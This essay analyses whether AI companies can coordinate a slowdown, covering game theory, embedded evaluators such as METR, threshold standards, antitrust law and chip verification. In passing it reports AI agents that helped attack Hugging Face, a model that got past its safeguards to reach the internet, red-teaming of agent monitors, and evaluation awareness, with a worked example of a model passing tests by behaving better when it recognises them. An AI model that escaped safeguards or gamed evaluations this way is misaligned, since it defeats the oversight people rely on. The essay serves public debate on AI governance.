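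The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that the world is racing towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI takes off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters a great deal in a Stag Hunt, because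 a company may be sure that its rival would like to slow down and still race for fear that the rival doesn't trust it. A public list of names from several companies reduces that fear in a way that private conversations between pairs of companies can't.

Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Most of the signatories can't make their employers do so. They signed as individuals, and though Amodei was among them, a chief executive's signature on a request to Washington doesn't bind his company. Altman gave the request some support. According to Axios, he said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials.

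### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make it more likely that companies will cooperate. Each one changes a number in the original example.

| Factor | What it means for two AI companies | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will pace | q rises |
| Shared upside | Pacing together is worth more | The 3 rises |
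| Low exposure | Pacing while the other races costs less | The 0 rises |
| Low advantage | Racing while the other paces gains less | The 4 falls |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | The 1 falls |

The July statement and the September endorsements gave the companies some reason to trust one another, but earlier promises are less encouraging. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified. Eight years later, according to Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic were both more concerned with beating each other than with safety.

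A company also has to be able to keep its word. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to find out that its own agents were responsible. A rival could believe that OpenAI sincerely intends to pace its AI development and still doubt that its managers would notice if part of the company did not. Companies build trust by being open about what they intend and do, as Askell and colleagues stress, but the most convincing information is often what competitors most want, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

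How much the companies would gain by slowing down together depends on how they used the time. A few months could help a lot if they can learn to control agents by studying the models they already have, but a pause would mostly postpone the important problems if those appear only in the next generation of models. OpenAI improved its monitoring after July while its largest planned training run was on hold, which suggests that a delay can be useful, at least for problems as basic as failing to monitor a test.

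In June private investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so it has a lot to lose if customers decide that it has fallen behind. Axios adds that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI by late July, so governments and savers also have something at stake. How much a company loses by slowing down alone, however, depends on how long it does so. A company that leads by two months and pauses for one should still be ahead afterwards.

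Recursive self-improvement mostly affects how much a company gains by racing while others slow down. If each model speeds up the work on the next, a small lead can grow, and the company that kept going may become impossible to catch. Close competition makes racing more tempting, because a company just behind the leader needs only a short burst of extra speed to pass it. However, Axios reports that openly available models were closing the gap with the leaders. When others can catch up quickly, a lead is worth less, which should make it easier for the top companies to slow down, but they also gain less time by doing so.

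The summer's incidents made the shared downside easier to see, because the alarm that followed was about the whole industry. But some people dispute the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, had replied to Clark and Favaro within days. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research to argue against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

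If IGP is right, the race may be healthy competition. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies. They would all earn more if they kept prices high together, but their failure to do so benefits customers. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving such problems, and Felstead (2026) warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. The payoff table therefore can't show whether the public should want AI companies to cooperate, because that depends on the evidence of danger.

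The table also leaves out that companies deal with each other repeatedly. One that breaks an agreement in March can expect its rivals to retaliate in April. This usually makes cooperation easier, and Askell and colleagues say that one-off examples make the problem look harder than it is. But they add that if progress is very fast, the situation may be closer to a one-off game, because a company that falls behind may never get the chance to retaliate. This exception matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019.

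### Would slowing alone change anything?

Clark and Favaro said that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they think the world needs.

Even so, a rival needs time to overtake the leader. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops work for three. For two months nobody has a more capable model than the leader's existing one, and then a rival overtakes. The leader has lost its place, which is a lot to lose for delaying the frontier by two months. But if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be as little as six months away, that delay is useful.

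In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. A company in second place could then use the leader's model to build a better one, so the frontier would keep moving, although Howard thinks it would "by definition" stand still. Each new leader would have to accept the same restriction, so Howard's rule depends on the agreement it was supposed to replace. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and offered the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do.

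A stronger argument for acting alone is that a company that stops training gives up money, which shows rivals and governments that it means what it says. *Pacing the Frontier* required little of its signatories. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a June post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that Anthropic stops improving its models for three months, puts everything into safety research, lets outsiders check, and asks other companies to join. The post argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure, since the heads of both have previously said they would stop if the others did. Slower rivals could not catch up by much in three months.

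The precedent in the post is Anthropic's decision in the spring to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Soon afterwards, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's information security agency, called for a German AI safety institute, which the post's author had not thought likely before. But holding back one model while continuing to develop others is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. According to one reply to the post, Anthropic could pause alone only once, with a very low chance of setting off a global pause.

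A company that makes a sacrifice by slowing down first can persuade rivals that it is serious. If the companies are in a Stag Hunt, that may be enough for the rivals to slow down too. If they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is no less attractive to the rivals than before, and they benefit from having one fewer competitor. Nobody outside these companies knows which game they are in, and their leaders may not know either.

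Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training models, and both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage to their competitors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

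Companies sometimes slow down alone, which a strict Prisoner's Dilemma would rule out, but the delays are modest. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) puts the average gap between new models at four months. If all research had to wait for the newest model, a 14-day delay would lengthen that cycle by about 12%. The real effect is probably smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

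It is too early to tell whether rivals will follow. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI. Amodei would support a full pause in frontier development only if others could verify it and China took part, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

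### What if the danger is extreme?

Some people at these companies think AI could kill everyone. It seems odd to describe them as weighing that risk against market share, and including the danger changes the example.

In the original payoffs, racing always gives a company 1 more than pacing. That can change if racing risks an accident that would hurt both companies equally, and the risk is the same whether one company races or both do. If X is the accident's probability multiplied by the harm to each company, a lone racer gets 4 − X, a lone pacer gets −X, and each gets 1 − X if both race. Pacing is still worse by 1 if the rival races, since the danger is there anyway, but it is better if the rival paces and X exceeds 1. If the rival paces with probability q, pacing is therefore better on average when q × X exceeds 1.

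Fear of disaster turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and the greater the fear, the less trust the companies need. To pace, a company must think its rival is more than 50% likely to pace if X is 2, but only more than 10% likely if X is 10. Leaders who sincerely expected a catastrophe would therefore be willing to slow down on fairly weak assurances.

More companies make this harder, because q is then the chance that all the rivals pace. With four rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of pacing, the chance that all four pace is about 6%, and X would have to exceed 16.

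The result also depends on the assumption that one racing company is as dangerous as two. If a second racing company makes the accident more likely, a company reduces the danger by slowing down alone. When that reduction is worth more than what the company loses by slowing down, it should slow down whatever the others do, and it no longer faces a collective action problem.

A comment under *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost*, also on LessWrong, similarly argues that a company should stop racing if it thinks disaster is almost certain, since its withdrawal can't make matters worse, and should race if it thinks disaster is impossible. Between these extremes, the comment argues, a company can justify continuing if it believes that it cares more about alignment than its competitors do and has better methods.

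Anthropic's position depends heavily on this belief. A company that holds it thinks that its own lead makes the world safer, and that slowing down alone would therefore increase the danger. Askell and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a company would rather that nobody built its system but builds it anyway because it thinks a rival's would be worse.

Several companies may each believe they are the most careful, but at most one can be right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about pausing alone also questions how much it matters who leads. The commenter argues that if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, any leading company will use it for that, since none wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is very hard, even the most careful company will probably fail. This argument goes too far, because alignment may be just hard enough that a careful company would succeed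 where a careless one would fail. But it does show that "better us than them" depends on a guess about how hard alignment is.

### Does the framing excuse each company?

A company can easily use the phrase "collective action problem" as an excuse, and the excuse is partly sound. If slowing down alone would only let someone more reckless take the lead, it makes little sense to blame a company for refusing. Juvshik notes that philosophers usually object to free riding because free riders fail to reciprocate when others contribute their share. That objection doesn't yet apply while nobody else is slowing down, because the company has nothing to reciprocate.

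Competition doesn't excuse every missing precaution, however, because many take too little time or money to lose a company the race. OpenAI could have monitored its July tests, and Anthropic could have checked that its test environments were offline. Competition may have encouraged them to rush, but neither company needed an agreement with its rivals to fix these problems, and OpenAI fixed its monitoring without one.

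Companies that take this framing seriously also acquire a duty to help make a joint slowdown possible. In the original example, a joint slowdown leaves each company better off by 2, so each should be willing to spend up to 2 on whatever makes it possible, such as outside inspectors or a law that binds everyone. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI companies in general. By this standard, Anthropic's record in June was mixed. In the week when Clark was asking for a brake pedal, the company welcomed an executive order from Trump that left government safety testing voluntary.

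Talk of a race can also make the race worse. Askell and colleagues usually make the pessimistic assumption that companies care only about profit, but they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If every chief executive says that no company can risk stopping, each gives the others a reason to believe it, and q falls. Anthropic's conditional promise raises q slightly. A rival that doubts the promise could test it by making the same one, with dates and inspectors.

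## What would common safety standards and outside scrutiny involve?

Clark said in Bangkok that companies should not make these decisions alone, and he wanted them to disclose how they secure and test their models. He did not describe what a shared standard would contain or how outsiders would check a company's claims. Amodei and Anthropic have published fuller proposals on both points, though Clark may not agree with every detail.

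### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to judge the alignment of both finished models and the training that produces them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, partly because of antitrust law.
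3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first step immediately, without waiting for rivals, and called on governments to make them match it. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, but he considers the first one the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

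Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study these dangers directly, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If that is the reason for slowing down, a good standard would cover what companies do with the extra time as well as how long the slowdown lasts.

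Altman had backed a coordinated slowdown in an interview the day before the essay appeared. Kahn reports that he also hinted the companies might announce one soon, and said he would have no problem telling investors that safety measures had cost them money. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman also told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Musk posted "Dario is right" on X and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

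Both men endorsed the general idea. In the remarks that Kahn and Gibson report, neither promised to admit evaluators, although each could have matched that step the same day. The White House Accord later included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### What embedded evaluators do

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators will red-team new models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

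METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack. METR's terms are the clearest so far. Six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

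METR reports to the public. Anthropic can't veto its findings, as Boero (2026) also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. This lets the company take out much of the evidence for a conclusion.

Anthropic has already had outside scrutiny of this kind, in METR's study of its AI research. The study began a month before Amodei's essay and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted some material, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it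 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is better than not knowing. They still have to trust METR's judgement.

The evaluators apparently can't stop a release. The terms EconoTimes reports don't give them that power, and Anthropic writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". METR's influence comes from what it can publish. A warning just before a launch might embarrass Anthropic into waiting, but only if the evaluators finish in time.

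### Why not just test the finished model?

METR also does more traditional evaluations, in which outsiders test a model shortly before its release. On 26 June it published a summary of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Updates*. Eleven days later, OpenAI launched the runs in which agents using that model helped attack Hugging Face.

Even if METR tested Sol well, testing one model before release reveals little about what hundreds of agents will do together in an internal experiment, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the trouble in July. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to use it, and talk to the staff. Someone with that access might have asked in early July why agents had taken down OpenAI's software service, or might have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did.

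METR tried something between the two approaches in the spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk from agents working inside each company.

Outside reviewers have caught mistakes. In February, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence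 alone.

METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and in October one of them did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. This work required competent people with access and no stake in the result, but not great philosophical insight into AI.

### How far does the bank comparison go?

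Amodei points out that banking already has something similar, with government supervisors who work inside banks alongside the employees. The comparison is good for access but much weaker for authority. A supervisor who is there all year can notice a bad decision while people are making it, which a visitor who gets a prepared set of documents usually can't do.

| | METR at Anthropic | Bank supervisor |
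|---|---|---|
| Employer | A nonprofit | A government agency |
| Basis for access | Anthropic's consent | Law |
| Reports | Public, with redactions | Mostly confidential |
| Power over the company | Publishes its findings | Can order changes |

Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR knows Anthropic can remove it if it becomes a nuisance, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. The terms for METR came out a month later and include a promise not to veto findings. That promise meets part of the objection, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

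Gyges's most serious complaint is about METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also points to METR's recent funding, which includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic.

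These facts are uncomfortable, but METR doesn't appear to have favoured Anthropic so far. It called the company's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it contradicted the company on whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. Subtler bias would be harder to detect, because an evaluator can publish harsh findings and still choose gentler questions without noticing.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

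METR takes nothing from AI companies except free computing credit, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

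By October, Anthropic was writing that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is so big that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it sells consulting work based on Claude, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Industry funding isn't always a problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees those banks must pay, and the banks can't choose a more agreeable supervisor. A compulsory levy on AI companies could work the same way. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

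Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Sending six people to each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would take 30 of them, leaving about five to design tests or investigate incidents. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement from METR's side that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests quickly enough.

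METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. That will pay for a lot of evaluators, but most people who understand frontier training runs already work for the companies that do them. This largely explains both the shortage of evaluators and their social ties to the companies. Hiring from outside this group would make evaluators more independent but somewhat less expert, at least for a few years.

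Adding evaluators also gives hackers more people to target. METR reported two security incidents this year, one involving the theft of a key for using public models, and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would be a much more attractive target.

### What must a standard specify?

Even if all the companies admit evaluators, the evaluators need something to check. A promise to "develop AI carefully" is useless because nobody can show that a company has broken it. A usable standard has to specify what to measure, what result requires action, and what the company must then do.

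Many companies already have documents of roughly this kind. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), a talk about them, uses the general name "frontier safety policy". The first ones were called responsible scaling policies, an idea METR helped formulate. These policies usually take the form of if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain protections in place if a model can do some dangerous thing.

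Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's view, the mid-July models may already have crossed it. According to Brinsa, METR also thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the speed-up as roughly two rather than less than two.

A later measurement shows how much depends on the wording. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. If their score on an index of capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. That is in fact METR's estimate of the ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny reports. Suppose a common standard set the line at 2. There are at least three ways to apply it:

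| Rule | Figure that decides | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must reach 2 | 1.9 | No |
| Evaluators must show that the ratio is above 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The company must show that the ratio is below 2 | 2.8 | Yes |

The rules use the same data and differ only in the burden of proof. The third rule seems more sensible than the second for a danger that might be hard to reverse, but it would also slow down companies whose true figure is well below 2.

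The baseline also matters. METR compares the present with a fixed past period. If a standard instead compared each year with the year before, a company that had doubled its speed and stayed there would get a ratio of 1 the next year, suggesting no further acceleration, even though it was still moving twice as fast as it originally had.

A standard for several companies also needs a common index, because otherwise each company can choose the one on which it appears slowest. Anthropic uses its own version of a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, and METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

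The least settled part is what a company should do once a model crosses a threshold. If the threshold is an early warning, that suggests preparing rather than halting, since the risk can still be low at that point. But if people can read the same data and disagree about whether the model has crossed it, the company has little reason to do anything differently. A common standard would have to specify who decides and what the company must then do, such as report to a regulator or slow its training schedule.

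Even the word "threshold" can be ambiguous. Gibson writes that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards and make sure it met "a critical cybersecurity threshold". The phrase could mean a level of protection that the model had to reach or a level of hacking ability that calls for more protection. A company that confused the two could do the opposite of what the standard requires.

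### Are the tests good enough?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

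Evaluators also use different methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that outsiders may need a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to repeat a test. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge the agent, but testing the whole agent is expensive.

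Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. Evaluators would see harm in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of their tests. If the standard allowed up to 5%, the model would pass even though its true rate of harm was twice the limit.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and evaluation awareness was among its concerns, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur. Anthropic's own incidents had the reverse problem, because the models apparently mistook reality for a test. In both cases, a test result depends on whether the model believes it is being tested.

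Embedded access should help with this because evaluators can read records of models doing ordinary work inside the company, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. They can also rerun past incidents with edited evidence, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. But a capable enough model might treat all its work as a possible test, in which case even ordinary records would make it look better behaved than it is.

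Cotra would rather have evaluators produce evidence than certify claims. In Cotra's view, they should work more like scientists, who form a hypothesis about a risk, look for ways to test it, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, whereas private sharing between companies has been tried and is very difficult, Cotra says. Independent scientists, who gain much less from speed, could argue for a different balance between speed and safety, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

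To an outsider who has to decide whether to believe these reports, it seems right to gather shared evidence before writing common standards. Without that evidence, companies would base the standards on whatever each of them already measures.

### What has Anthropic done since September?

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had begun to follow them voluntarily. Besides the embedded evaluators, the main new steps are the two delays announced on 30 November.

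The 14-day wait before using a new model in research comes closest to a usable standard. The length of the wait is exact, and METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to check whether anyone used the model early. But somebody has to define when a model "advances the frontier", and Anthropic could drop the rule after the trial. The January date for pre-training is easy to verify, but there is no threshold the models must meet before pre-training can start again. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the steps over time.

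He expects such steps to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies usually become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

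The need to recruit researchers may well lead a rival to admit outside evaluators, since doing so barely slows it down. It is less likely to lead a rival to delay a training run, because many talented researchers want to work on the most capable model.

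## What stands in the way of an agreement between companies or countries?

A company that won't delay a training run alone might do so if its rivals agreed to the same delay. But American companies that signed such an agreement could be breaking antitrust law, and they would struggle to check that everyone kept to it. The agreement also wouldn't bind their Chinese competitors.

### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

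Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that courts prohibit them without weighing benefits and harms, however good the companies' reasons were.

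Under antitrust law, agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A judge might also suspect that a pause could be profitable, since training a frontier model is expensive and customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

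A court might decide that AI is different and apply the rule of reason, but the companies could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition is good, so anyone who thinks it is too dangerous for a particular industry has to persuade Congress. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. That is a decent argument, but the engineers could have made much the same one about people who drive over bridges, who aren't the engineers' customers either.

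If companies agreed to a pause and lost an antitrust suit over it, they could owe three times what the plaintiffs lost. A pause that cost business customers $2 billion could therefore leave the companies owing $6 billion. A friendly administration couldn't remove this risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

The legal risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. Felstead considers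 it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite the penalties that made pacing worthwhile in the example with two companies.

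The delays Anthropic announced on 30 November carry little of this risk because the company adopted them alone. If rivals discussed timing privately and then each announced a similar delay, a court could infer an agreement from their behaviour. Careful lawyers would therefore discourage such talks, but companies would probably struggle to coordinate without them.

### Sharing tests, setting thresholds, delaying training

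Antitrust law is a much bigger problem for some kinds of safety cooperation than for others.

| What the companies do | What a court would probably ask | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Did they also exchange product plans or prices? | Low |
| Agree on a safety threshold | Must a company hold back a model that crosses it? | Low if each decides for itself, high if all must stop |
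| Agree to delay training | Is this a limit on output? | High |

Companies already share some test methods. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models, but only ones that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared attracting regulators if they included unreleased models. If so, the fear is harmful because it keeps companies from jointly testing unreleased models, one of which caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

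A common threshold is harder to classify. If companies only agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, they have written a technical standard, as industries do all the time. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, they have agreed to limit output under certain conditions, which is more useful but also riskier.

The companies could instead agree on the protections that a model needs at each level and leave each company free to release its model as soon as those are in place. That is probably safer because it would set a minimum quality rather than a maximum quantity, although the engineers also said that they were protecting quality.

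An agreement to delay training is the hardest to defend, but companies may also get into legal difficulty over commitments less explicit than a pause. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Stopping competition might count as a unilateral decision, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. Felstead thinks the arrangement might be an unlawful agreement if OpenAI ever acted on the promise.

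### What could an exemption or guidance change?

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss, so the companies in the example above would owe $2 billion instead of $6 billion. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes allowing restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if they are temporary and open to review.

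Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would help companies warn one another about incidents like those of the summer, but it would not by itself let them slow down together.

The simplest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead admits that this is the least likely option in the near term.

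The government could act without Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines that described "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors. They called the guidelines outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Companies can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan.

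Guidance would reassure companies about what federal officials are likely to do, but it can't stop a state or a customer from suing. It could be enough for joint tests of unreleased models, where the legal risk is already modest, but probably not for a joint pause.

Felstead doesn't want a general exemption from antitrust law, because the AI industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. That seems right. Antitrust law gives companies good reason to want a statute before they delay training together, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell each other how their tests went wrong.

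### What would inspectors have to check?

A legal agreement would still need a way to catch cheats. Inspectors could check the chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs, and how companies use AI in their own research.

| What to check | Possible method | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them at the factory and track who buys them | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
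| Data centres | Look for large buildings and heavy power use, then visit | Rent computers abroad or use many small sites |
| Training runs | Inspect records, or fit chips with devices that log their use | Disguise training as work for customers |
| AI used in research | Put evaluators inside the company | Keep some projects away from them |

Chips are the best place to start enforcing an agreement because so few companies make them. In an article about Anthropic's June proposal, written for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein says that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacturing. Goldstein argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling this supply chain, including through physical verification mechanisms.

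Counting could still work if it started now, even though so many chips are already in use. Goldstein also reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, which means it more than quadruples each year. If that continued, chips made after the count began would provide at least three-quarters of all capacity within a year, and fifteen-sixteenths within two. But it would require every important manufacturer to take part, including those in China.

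Small hidden stocks of chips might not matter much. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips and 90 days, or 9 million chip-days (the numbers are invented). Someone with 5,000 smuggled chips would need 1,800 days, almost five years. The danger grows as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, the same chips could do it in 180 days.

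A large company that had declared all its chips could cheat much faster. If it used a million chips to answer customers' questions, it could move 10% of them to a forbidden training run and finish in 90 days. Customers might notice slightly slower answers, but the data centre would look the same from outside.

### Why is training easier to hide than missiles?

Clark and Favaro drew a comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and used satellite images and on-site inspections to check on each other (Tham, 2026, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*).

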